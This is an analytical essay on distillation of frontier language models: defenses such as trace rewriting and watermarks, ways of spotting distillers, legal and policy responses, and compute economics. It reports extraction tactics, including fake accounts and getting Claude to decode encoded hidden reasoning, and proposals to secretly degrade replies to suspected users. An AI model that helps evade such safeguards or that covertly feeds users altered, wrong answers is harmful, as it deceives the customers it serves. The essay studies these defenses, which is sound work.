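In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), Ma, Yeoh and colleagues had a second model rewrite each trace so that it stayed coherent but trained students poorly. They used a third model to search for the rewriting instructions that did the most damage. The most effective ones cut student accuracy by up to 61.3%, leaving the students below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH.

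That improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the rewriting model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, is far larger than the teacher and corrected some of its mistakes. A leading developer doesn't have a much stronger model to correct its best one, and it would have to pay for a second model to process every reply. Ma and colleagues tested two adaptive trainers, one who paraphrased the traces and one who gave more weight to informative steps, and the students got even worse in both cases. But Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting can considerably lower the quality of the reasoning, so users may get worse reasoning even when the final answers are correct.

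In *Answer-then-Edit*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) reduce each trace to an outline, merge some of its steps, and tell the teacher to turn the result back into dense, formal prose that leaves out intermediate steps. The final answer never changes, so the teacher's accuracy stays the same. The table shows their results on GSM8K, in percent.

| Model | No defense | Antidistillation sampling | Edited reasoning |
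|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90.7 | 71.7 | 90.7 |
| Llama student, 3 billion parameters | 66.3 | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| Llama student, 1 billion | 35.1 | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 74.2 | 38.9 | 11.2 |
| Gemma student, 1 billion | 46.2 | 19.3 | 14.7 |

The editing roughly doubles the processing for each reply. A language model judged the edited traces to be at most 6.2% less natural than the originals, but a user who wants to check a calculation still needs the missing steps. The main experiments also didn't test a trainer who adapts to the editing. Reducing the traces to bare outlines, without the later stages, lowered the Qwen student's score from 74.2% to 48.3%. Outlines resemble summaries, and students trained on summaries caught up after reinforcement learning, so some of the protection in the table might disappear in the same way.

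Hartman and colleagues aim for changes that a rival wouldn't notice. They look for sentences that the model keeps attending to later in the trace, and delete those in which it plans, expresses doubt or checks its work. These sentences steer the reasoning but contain few of the facts or calculations. The final answers again stay the same. On MATH, deleting five sentences lowered a language model's rating of the traces only from 4.62 to 4.34 out of 5, but deleting 30 lowered it to 2.56.

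Hartman and colleagues only partly succeeded in hiding the defense. The shortened traces stayed closer in meaning to the originals than traces from antidistillation sampling did, but they were less predictable to another language model, which is a common test for odd text. The team also tested the defense against a trainer who asked each question four times and kept the longest reply to avoid the deletions. This didn't restore the students' performance and sometimes lowered it further. The defense also lowered student performance when the teacher was a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model.

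Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, instead train a small add-on to the teacher that adjusts its token probabilities. They need a proxy student only during training. Generating a batch of replies took 31.5 seconds with the add-on, compared with 25.8 without a defense and 89.2 with antidistillation sampling.

At a mild setting of the defense, the teacher still scored 89.7% on GSM8K and a Llama student reached 55.5%, compared with 61.0% under antidistillation sampling at the same teacher accuracy. A stronger setting lowered the student's score to 34.2%, but it also lowered the teacher's to 65.1%. Dao and colleagues also tested a trainer who discarded the fifth of the traces that looked most surprising. The student's score then rose to 56.4% at the mild setting and 44.6% at the strong one, so filtering undid more of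 the stronger defense's effect. Only 36 of the 50 altered traces they checked at one setting were strictly valid, which is a problem for anyone who reads the reasoning.

In their main experiments, none of these four groups gave the student a round of reinforcement learning after the copying. The methods also protect readable reasoning, which the leading American providers no longer show. They could let a provider display it again, but they don't protect the final answers, which most of the methods are designed to preserve.

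That is a serious gap for coding agents, because their edits and commands have to work, and a rival can train on these without seeing the reasoning in between. Jiang's coding results suggest that removing explanations does little to protect this kind of skill. Javaheri and colleagues give a similar example from mathematics. When a researcher and a distiller both ask for a proof, a provider that leaves out steps harms both of them.

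Some providers have begun to alter what their agents return. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained two such measures. One silently adds made-up tool descriptions to a session, and the other summarizes the agent's reasoning between actions.

### Marks that a student inherits

A provider that can't prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. It can add a watermark, a hidden pattern in its model's outputs that a student model learns when trained on them. The provider can later query a suspected copy and check its outputs for the pattern.

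Many older watermarks don't work well for detecting distillation. Ma and colleagues tested one that swaps words for synonyms. With five test questions, it gave a false alarm in more than three quarters of the trials on models that had not copied anything. Another, which makes the teacher slightly favor certain tokens, left no detectable trace in two Llama students.

The researchers' own watermark is an arbitrary link between a trigger phrase and a target phrase, which the rewriting model works into 10% of the traces. If a suspected model responds to the trigger with the target, it has probably learned from those traces. With five questions, the test detected an 8-billion-parameter Llama student in all 100 trials and a small Qwen student in 98%. It detected a 3-billion-parameter Llama student in only 55% of trials with five questions, but in 99% with 20. The false alarm rate was zero with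 five questions and at most 2% with 20. The watermark didn't reduce the teacher's accuracy.

The watermark survived when the researchers paraphrased the traces, cut out the text around equals signs, or used a training method designed to remove watermarks. All three also made the student worse at mathematics. However, the researchers assumed that the student has a single teacher and that its trainer doesn't know what to look for.

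A watermark like this might have helped settle whether Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers, especially since anyone can download K3 and query it. But it would not have shown how Moonshot got the text. DeepSeek says its base model learned from OpenAI's answers on ordinary web pages, and another developer's model could pick up a watermark the same way if customers had posted enough marked text. The provider would still need account records to show that someone had broken its rules. By then the copied model would already exist, and nobody could withdraw it if its weights were public.

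### Spotting the distillers

A provider can apply a defense only to suspected distillers, so that it doesn't degrade its service for everyone. To identify them, it can judge each request separately or look for patterns across many requests and accounts. A single request often reveals very little about whether the sender is distilling. The Frontier Model Forum notes that distillers' methods, such as having a model grade answers and explain its grading, also have benign uses.

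Patterns across accounts are more revealing but take time to appear, and distillers spread their traffic over many accounts. Javaheri and colleagues think that providers' existing systems for finding these patterns probably detect campaigns only in hindsight. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was active, but MiniMax still collected more than 13 million exchanges.

Another idea is to make the replies to many accounts less useful when combined. Hartman and colleagues describe a 2026 method that coordinates the random choices a model makes when different accounts ask similar questions. Each customer gets a normal reply, but a distiller with thousands of accounts gets less variety. The provider therefore doesn't need to decide who is a distiller.

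Most targeted defenses do require that decision, and even an accurate classifier will flag many honest customers if distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, about the number Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June. A classifier that catches 90% of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 22,500 distillers' accounts and 9,750 honest ones. If the provider has ten million accounts and distillers still hold 25,000 of them, the classifier will flag nearly 100,000 honest accounts, or 82% of the accounts it flags.

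The effect on those customers depends on how the developer responds to a flagged request. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, Anthropic openly passes it to Opus 4.8, so the customer still gets an honest attempt at an answer. The inconvenience can still be considerable. Fallbacks occurred on 35% of SWE-Marathon's coding tasks, though the cybersecurity classifier may account for many of them.

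In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended a less open measure, subtly altering replies to suspected distillers. Secrecy is attractive because a distiller who notices a ban or a weaker model can move to another account. But an honest customer who is wrongly suspected can't notice the changes either, so they can't complain or double-check the replies, and they might put subtly faulty code into a product. Independent testers are especially likely to be affected because, like distillers, they send large batches of difficult questions. Their published scores would then be based on altered replies that ordinary customers don't get.

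There is also little evidence that subtle errors would do the distiller much harm. Jiang replaced up to 30% of a teacher's replies with plausible but wrong ones. The student's scores in mathematics and coding hardly changed, and only its conversational score fell, from 8.20 to 7.63 out of ten. The replies weren't checked before training, and a distiller who ran the code and compared the answers with known solutions could discard many of the errors. Honest customers who were sent the same replies would also have received wrong answers up to 30% of the time.

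Refusing or diverting requests on a narrow subject is more promising, because the provider can decide that the protection is worth the drawbacks. Anthropic's restrictions on cybersecurity questions apparently stopped Zhipu from copying Claude Fable's skills in that area. But Zhipu could copy similar skills from another company's model, so such a block prevents copying only if every leading provider has one.

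### How much time the defenses buy

In the formula for the lag, $L = r + d + \delta/g$, a defense can lengthen the copying time $d$ or raise the copying loss $\delta$. The effect on $d$ looks small. Libon and colleagues' more careful trainer needed about twice as many requests. At Alibaba's peak rate of collection, that would add only hours to a process of about three months. Reconstructing traces from summaries also takes little compute compared with reinforcement learning, which a serious follower would do anyway. A follower short of compute would lose more time, because it would need reinforcement learning to make up for a worse starting point.

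A higher copying loss could matter more. If a defense doubled $\delta$ from 3 points to 6, the lag in the starting case would grow from six months to eight and the capability gap from 9 points to 12. If the leader were improving twice as fast, the same defense would add only one month to the lag. No experiment has shown a loss of this size in a large student after reinforcement learning, and results from small students suggest that much of the initial loss disappears. The loss is also limited because a follower can discard data that doesn't help its model, so a defense can at most remove the benefit of copying.

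Sending suspected distillers to an older model affects a different part of the formula. If it works, they can copy only what the leader released earlier. This in effect raises $r$ for them, as if the leader had held back its newest model for longer, while other customers keep their access. The lag then grows by the age difference between the two models, which was less than two weeks for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

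## Terms of service, access bans and withheld models

Providers and governments can also restrict who uses a model. Contract terms, customer bans and identity checks make copying slower and more expensive, and by November 2026 there were signs that American safeguards were delaying Chinese developers. But when one American company has shut followers out, they have turned to another. A developer can fully protect a model from distillation only by not selling it, and withholding it adds little to the developer's lead if other leading developers keep selling theirs.

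### What the terms forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from using their services to train competing models. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use prohibited using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using Claude to build a competing product or service, including by training competing models. Google's terms for the Gemini API barred developing competing models and attempting to extract the model's parameters or training data.

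OpenAI's terms restricted what customers do with the output, whereas Anthropic's restricted what they use the service for. Alibaba's alleged use of Claude to help build reinforcement learning environments would therefore break Anthropic's rule even if no Qwen model was trained on Claude's text.

None of the three companies banned distillation outright. OpenAI let business customers use its outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's models, and to train models that sort or classify data if they kept those models in-house. What counts as competing is less clear. A general chatbot or coding agent obviously competes with ChatGPT or Claude, but a small model that a bank trains on Claude's answers to handle its customers' questions may not.

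### Why lawsuits are a weak threat

A provider could sue for breach of contract, but the company that trains the model may never have agreed to the terms. Chinese developers mostly reached Claude through resellers with false identities, and SenseTime allegedly bought recorded conversations from data vendors. The provider would first have to show who was behind the accounts. If it won in an American court, it would still need a Chinese court to recognize the judgment before it could collect from a company with all its assets in China.

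Even against an American defendant, the claim might fail. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that it is doubtful such terms can be enforced. They found that providers had suspended accounts but that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction. One difficulty is that federal copyright law can override a contract that restricts copying text the law leaves free to copy.

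AI-written text is probably free to copy under American copyright law, which requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. A customer who heavily edits a model's answer may own a copyright in the result, but the model's developer would not. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign any rights they have in the outputs to their customers, so they would be suing over rights they had already given away.

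Trade-secret law protects information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, which is hard to argue for replies sold to the public. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a novel question whether systematically extracted outputs qualify. A court could more easily treat hidden reasoning traces as trade secrets, because Anthropic returns only an encoded reference to Claude's full reasoning. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. American law allows competitors to learn a product's secrets by taking it apart, but not by misrepresenting who they are, so the fake accounts would also strengthen a trade-secret claim.

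The fake accounts matter even more in criminal law. Just Security considers unauthorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act a more direct fit than trade-secret theft, because the campaigns used fraudulent credentials to get around access restrictions. According to Anthropic, some accounts also used stolen credit cards and legitimate companies' API keys. But prosecutors could rarely bring someone in China to trial.

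In May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, recommended that Congress criminalize intentional distillation that violates terms of service. Such a law would remove much of the doubt about whether the conduct is illegal, but it would not make defendants in China any easier to bring to court. It would also give companies considerable power to decide, by rewriting their terms, which uses of their products are crimes.

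### The charge of hypocrisy

The leading developers trained their models on other people's text, often without permission. After Anthropic's February disclosure, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Johnson is milder, writing in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that it is far from settled who ultimately owns the data in AI systems.

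Just Security replies that the Chinese campaigns involved tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts and that authors can sue American developers in American courts. It adds that the US government has its own interest in keeping advanced capabilities away from the Chinese military, whatever the developers did.

A copyright case against Anthropic supports a distinction between how a developer gets text and what it does with it. In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic later settled with the authors for $1.5 billion.

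By the same standard, a developer that trains on ChatGPT's answers from public web pages, as DeepSeek says it did unintentionally, is doing roughly what OpenAI did with other people's pages. The charge of hypocrisy is therefore strong against any claim that a model's maker owns its outputs, but weak against the complaint about fake identities and stolen payment details, because that complaint is about access.

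In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry accuses the United States of double standards on different grounds, pointing out that some American companies have disclosed distilling large numbers of Chinese models. But Chinese developers publish many of those models under licenses that permit distillation.

### Bans and identity checks

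Because lawsuits are unlikely to achieve much, providers mostly rely on refusing service. Anthropic has long refused to sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies could still buy access through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* barred any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic's reasons included distillation and the risk that governments could force such companies to share data or help the military. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

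An ownership rule works on companies that sign up under their own names, but not on a reseller that invents customers. Moonshot allegedly spread the customer requests it forwarded to Claude over 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account sent fewer than six requests a day on average, so banning one would have blocked very few of Moonshot's requests. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

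Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organization and ban the whole group of accounts. It also requires some users to verify their identity, for example when an account seems to belong to a reseller or to operate from China, Russia or Iran, and it bans those who fail. Checking everyone would be more thorough, but it would burden honest customers, and resellers could still use stolen or borrowed identities. Identity checks mainly raise the price of a fake account, which a follower will pay if it values the data highly enough.

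The resellers also sell access to other American companies' models, so what one provider learns about them is useful to the others. A provider could share, for example, the network addresses and payment patterns of a group of fake accounts. Anthropic says it shares findings with other developers and the authorities. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others can also exchange findings through the Frontier Model Forum.

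Competitors that exchange information about distillation risk breaking antitrust law. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an April Bloomberg report that such sharing remained limited because companies were unsure what the rules allowed. Its writer thinks that narrow exchanges of security information would probably survive in court, but that cautious company lawyers will discourage them. His organization, the Law Reform Institute, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for a statement like their 2014 one, which reassured companies about sharing cybersecurity information. A critical commentary from Fudan University in China presents the cooperation as part of a new round of technology controls coordinated between American companies and their government.

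### What Washington has done

The White House set out its policy on April 23, 2026, in the memorandum *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*, or NSTM-4. Asia Times quotes Michael Kratsios as writing in it that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists the memo's four commitments for the government: to share information with AI companies about the methods and people involved, help companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

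Only the last of these could punish anyone, and the administration said only that it would "explore" it. The think tank IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* calls for specific accountability mechanisms and for a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. In June, CNAS (2026), another think tank, judged existing defenses insufficient and urged the government to identify, punish and deter distillers directly. That month, President Trump also ordered military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from theft by foreign adversaries, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

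The main bill in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Its sponsors introduced it on April 15, according to The Next Web, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. The vote was unanimous, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The center had found no systematic way in existing law for the government to share intelligence with targeted companies or to identify the actors behind the campaigns.

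The bill would work in stages:

1. Within 180 days, the executive branch would determine which foreign entities had extracted capabilities from American models and who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts.
2. It would put them on a public list and report to Congress, with annual updates for three years.
3. A committee of government departments would vote on whether to add them, and some majority-owned affiliates, to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that requires exporters to get a license.
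4. The president could freeze their property but would not have to.

Just Security argues that the choice in the last stage gives the president leverage, because he can offer to hold off on penalties if a company stops distilling. The assessment might be as valuable as the penalties, because it would have to examine how much distillation contributes to each company's development, which the public evidence does not show for any of them.

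The bill does not seem to have become law. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, and by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). But on November 15, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass the distillation bill. A second, bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The guidance would help companies defend themselves, but the bill wouldn't penalize distillers.

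### Sanctions threatened and withheld

Under existing law, the Commerce Department can blacklist a Chinese developer by adding it to the Entity List if the department has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the developer acts against US security or foreign policy interests. An interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms by June 2026, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). As of mid-October, the government had still listed no one over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

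In November, the Commerce Department added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. They include several linked to Megaspeed, which runs Nvidia chips in the region, and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The department cited the risk that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users, and did not cite distillation. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the department did not say any diversion had taken place.

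Zhipu's case shows that putting a company on the Entity List may do little to stop distillation. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernize the Chinese military, and eighteen months later Anthropic was recording millions of exchanges from it. The list restricts exports to named companies, but a listed company can get access through a reseller that uses a false identity. Listed Chinese companies have also set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks.

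Blocking sanctions would hurt more, because they could cut a developer off from American payments, hosting and cloud services. They would also affect American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that such models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. The investigation obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The committees nevertheless recommend penalizing illicit extraction.

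Beijing has threatened to respond. Five days after Kratsios accused Moonshot in July, China Daily's *China calls on US to stop threatening sanctions against AI firms* (2026) reported China's demand that Washington drop its threats. At the Chengdu talks that month, Chinese officials defended distillation and made no concrete commitments. On September 9, a day after the American agencies' advisory, the commerce ministry said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress its AI companies. In the same statement, carried by Xinhua, the ministry said China was willing to discuss AI in the intergovernmental dialogue the two presidents had agreed to hold.

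The ministry didn't say what the countermeasures would be. American AI companies sell little in China, so Just Security considers restrictions on critical minerals the more serious possibility. China has imposed such restrictions before, and the United States has little capacity to process heavy rare earths. This risk gives the administration a reason to keep threatening penalties without imposing them, though the threat becomes less convincing each time a campaign goes unpunished.

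### Signs of delay

By late November 2026, there was some evidence that American measures were working. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). A person familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards had slowed its work too (Constantin, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, 2026).

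This is close to the test that could distinguish between the two explanations for a short lag. Beren expected that cutting off American models would barely slow Chinese developers. If safeguards delayed GLM-5.5, he was at least partly wrong. In the toy model, a three-month delay would increase the copying time $d$ from 3 months to 6, which would increase the lag from 6 months to 9 and the gap from 9 points to 13.5.

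But a late release is a rough measure of capability. Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on November 23, and says a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter model match models three or four times its size. If that is true, Zhipu's progress may have slowed less than its release schedule suggests. The explanation for the delay also comes from one unnamed person, who said safeguards were only part of the cause.

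A new restriction on computing power, which took effect on November 19, will make the effect of safeguards even harder to isolate. Data centers outside the United States now need a license to give Chinese companies access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Reuters' sources said this could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, which rents computing power abroad to train its models, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. If followers fall behind in 2027, the cause could as easily be limited computing power as reduced access to Claude's answers.

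### Withholding the model

A follower must be able to query a model to distill it. Anthropic reports that all the campaigns it has found since February targeted generally available models. It has seen no attempts on Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, both of which are limited to approved customers. Some attempts may have escaped notice, but a provider can monitor a short list of known partners far more easily than millions of accounts.

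A provider can also withhold part of a model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities. According to Anthropic, when Zhipu gave up on copying those abilities, its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

Full withholding could extend the lead much more. In the toy model, a leader that waits seven months instead of one to sell each finished model doubles the lag from 6 months to $7 + 3 + 3/1.5 = 12$ and the capability gap from 9 points to $1.5 \times 10 + 3 = 18$. No other measure has as large an effect. Even a technical defense that doubled the copying loss would add only two months to the lag.

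The calculation assumes that followers have only one leader to copy. Suppose instead that there are two leaders, A and B, that improve at the same rate, with B's best model $b$ points below A's. A follower will copy whichever gives it the better student, so it trails A by the smaller of two gaps:

$$G = \min\big\{\,g(r_A + d) + \delta,\;\; g(r_B + d) + \delta + b\,\big\}$$

The table shows how much A gains by waiting.

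| Case | Lag behind A | Gap behind A |
|---|---|---|
| Both leaders sell after one month | 6 months | 9 points |
| Both wait seven months | 12 months | 18 points |
| Only A waits, and B is equally good | 6 months | 9 points |
| Only A waits, and B is 3 points behind | 8 months | 12 points |

If only A waits, it gains nothing when B is equally good and two months when B is 3 points behind. To gain the full six months by waiting alone, A would have to be at least 9 points ahead of everyone who sells.

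According to Constantin, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to copy, Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's, whose latest releases made them attractive substitutes. Leading developers could in principle agree to hold their models back together, but an agreement among competitors to restrict what they sell would raise much more serious antitrust problems than sharing the addresses of fake accounts. A government could require a delay, but only from developers within its jurisdiction.

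### What withholding costs

AI companies spend billions of dollars on training and recover the money through subscriptions and API fees. If A delays the sale of each model by six months, its products are always 9 points weaker than they could be. In the last case in the table, B's product would be 6 points better than A's, even though A has the better model in-house. Many customers would presumably go to B, and A would lose much more revenue than Anthropic gave up by excluding Chinese-owned companies.

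Withholding doesn't even help A compete with the follower for customers. However long the leaders wait, the follower's copy is always about 7.5 points below the best model on sale, because the wait delays both equally. The additional lead is useful only inside A, for research or security, and earns no fees. A company under pressure from investors therefore has little reason to withhold a model merely to stop distillation.

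Developers have also withheld models for reasons other than distillation. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Distillation was not the stated reason, but the pause keeps followers from copying those models while it lasts. Amodei also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, which helps followers because they can keep improving in the meantime.

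Withholding a model protects it from distillation but not from theft. Toner warns that American AI companies are vulnerable to hackers and to their own employees. Someone who stole a model's weights would have the model itself rather than a weaker copy, and would not have to wait for its release.

Followers can also match a withheld model in other ways. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee cites this finding and concludes that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. But Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview internally on February 24, so the true lag at the time of the September report was a little more than six months.

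That lead is still far shorter than withholding the model should have made it. Zhipu could not have copied Mythos Preview itself, because Anthropic never put it on general sale. But Zhipu could use the other American company's model to solve hacking challenges that Zhipu had built from public vulnerability data. The finding covers only cybersecurity, and Zhipu may remain much further behind in other skills, but cybersecurity was the skill that led Anthropic to withhold the model.

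## Whether distillation can make up for a tenfold compute gap

Distillation can probably make up for part of a tenfold compute gap, but not all. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, published by Epoch AI in April 2026, reaches this conclusion and estimates that training on leaders' outputs narrows such a gap severalfold. The evidence for the estimate is thin, and the history of the gap between American and Chinese models can't confirm it because other explanations fit that history about as well.

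A tenfold gap is realistic. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. A developer with so little compute can run fewer experiments, train only smaller models and serve fewer customers. To keep up, it has to get much more out of each chip than the leaders do.

### Gains that only the follower gets

Epoch AI considers three ways to do this: inventing better methods than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs. Each one narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than it helps the leaders. Suppose that a leader has $R$ times the follower's compute, and that a new technique makes the leader's compute go $m_L$ times as far and the follower's $m_F$ times as far. The effective gap is then

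$$R \times \frac{m_L}{m_F}$$

If the leader has 10 times the follower's compute ($R = 10$) and the technique makes everyone's compute go four times as far, the gap is still 10. If only the follower benefits, the gap falls to 2.5, and the follower can compete as if it had 40% of the leader's compute instead of 10%. If the leader gets a twofold gain and the follower a fourfold one, the gap is 5.

Leaders also gain from distillation, because they train on their own models' outputs. Lambert notes in Interconnects that leaders keep some models in-house to generate training data. But a leader has no stronger outside model to learn from, so followers should gain more.

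### Inventing methods and copying them

Epoch AI doubts that followers can invent methods faster than leaders. Limited compute does push followers to use it efficiently, and they lose less when a risky idea fails because their training runs are smaller. DeepSeek, for example, developed GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind R1-Zero. But developers need compute to test ideas, and most of their compute goes to experiments. Some inventions also save more compute at larger scale, including the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

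The leaders can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for the cost of living, the leaders' pay is still about twice as high. The Transformer and reasoning models both came from companies with plenty of compute, Google and OpenAI.

Copying methods is easier than inventing them. A small academic team built a system similar to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, knowing only the broad outline of its design. It scored 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and used about half as much compute by Epoch AI's estimate.

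Reasoning models are a more impressive example. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train R1, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. If that guess is right, DeepSeek overcame a tenfold gap in training compute once, on at least some benchmarks. Epoch AI considers reasoning models an exception, because few new methods bring such large gains.

Copying methods also helps both sides. Researchers move between companies in both directions, and leaders can read the papers that Chinese developers publish. Even a follower that understood a new method immediately would need about three months for a training run, while the leaders kept improving. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copied methods could offset a tenfold compute gap.

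### The evidence for a several-fold gain

Training on leaders' outputs is the strongest candidate for offsetting a compute gap because it helps followers more than leaders. Epoch AI bases its estimate of the gain on three comparisons, none of them designed to measure it.

The first uses the Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Epoch AI compares the compute that went into pretraining them with the compute behind other models' scores. The distilled models needed several times less for a given score on GPQA, the science test, and at least a hundred times less on MATH. The copying itself cost almost nothing. Three passes through 4 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model take about

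$$6 \times (32 \times 10^9) \times (12 \times 10^9) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{21}$$

operations, less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to train R1.

Epoch AI points out that the results on the two tests differ so much that it is hard to draw a general conclusion. DeepSeek's examples were mostly mathematics and code, so MATH shows the gain where it should be largest. The comparison also counts only pretraining compute. The distilled models write thousands of tokens of reasoning per answer, so each answer uses up some of the compute saved. Part of the gain comes from reasoning at length, which a developer can teach through reinforcement learning without a teacher model.

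The second comparison covers more skills. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. For models of equal size, training compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so Olmo 3 used roughly a sixth of the compute. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation. Even that limit is uncertain, because the competing models may also have been distilled from stronger ones. Alibaba, for instance, distilled its small Qwen3 models from larger ones. If the competing models were also distilled, the comparison doesn't show how much compute distillation saves over training without it.

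The third comparison is between OpenAI's "mini" models and the larger models they were distilled from. Judging by their speed, the mini models plausibly have several times fewer parameters. People who compared answers side by side preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

The loss is larger on a broader test, the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150.0 and GPT-5 mini 145.9. At the index's usual pace of 14 points a year, that gap equals about three and a half months of progress. GPT-5.4 mini scored 7.2 points below GPT-5.4, or about six months. OpenAI hasn't published the models' sizes, and it could train the mini models on full token probabilities, which API customers don't get.

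The comparisons also use different measures: pretraining compute, tokens and parameters. A model with a quarter of the parameters takes a quarter of the compute to train only if it is trained on the same number of tokens, and developers often train small models on more tokens. A several-fold gain is therefore a reasonable guess, but we can't tell from this evidence whether the gain is twofold or sixfold.

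### How much of the work copying can replace

The calculation that turned a tenfold gap into one of 2.5 assumes that copying makes all of a follower's compute go four times as far. If it saves compute on only a share $s$ of the work, and cuts the cost of that share by a factor of $k$, the overall gain is

$$m_F = \frac{1}{(1 - s) + s/k}$$

The table uses $k = 4$ and a starting gap of 10, and assumes that the leader gains nothing.

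| Share of the work that copying makes cheaper | Overall gain | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 75% | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 8.1 |

To close a tenfold compute gap, distillation would have to eliminate at least 90% of the compute the follower would otherwise need. Even if the copied part of the work required no compute, that part would have to be one that normally takes at least 90% of the total.

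The share of compute that distillation can replace is unknown, but it is probably well below 100%. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend more on experiments than on final training runs. Reinforcement learning is also hard to replace. Lambert explains in Interconnects that most of its compute goes into generating text, which the model being trained has to write itself. Copied examples can give this stage a better start, but the follower still needs the compute to run it.

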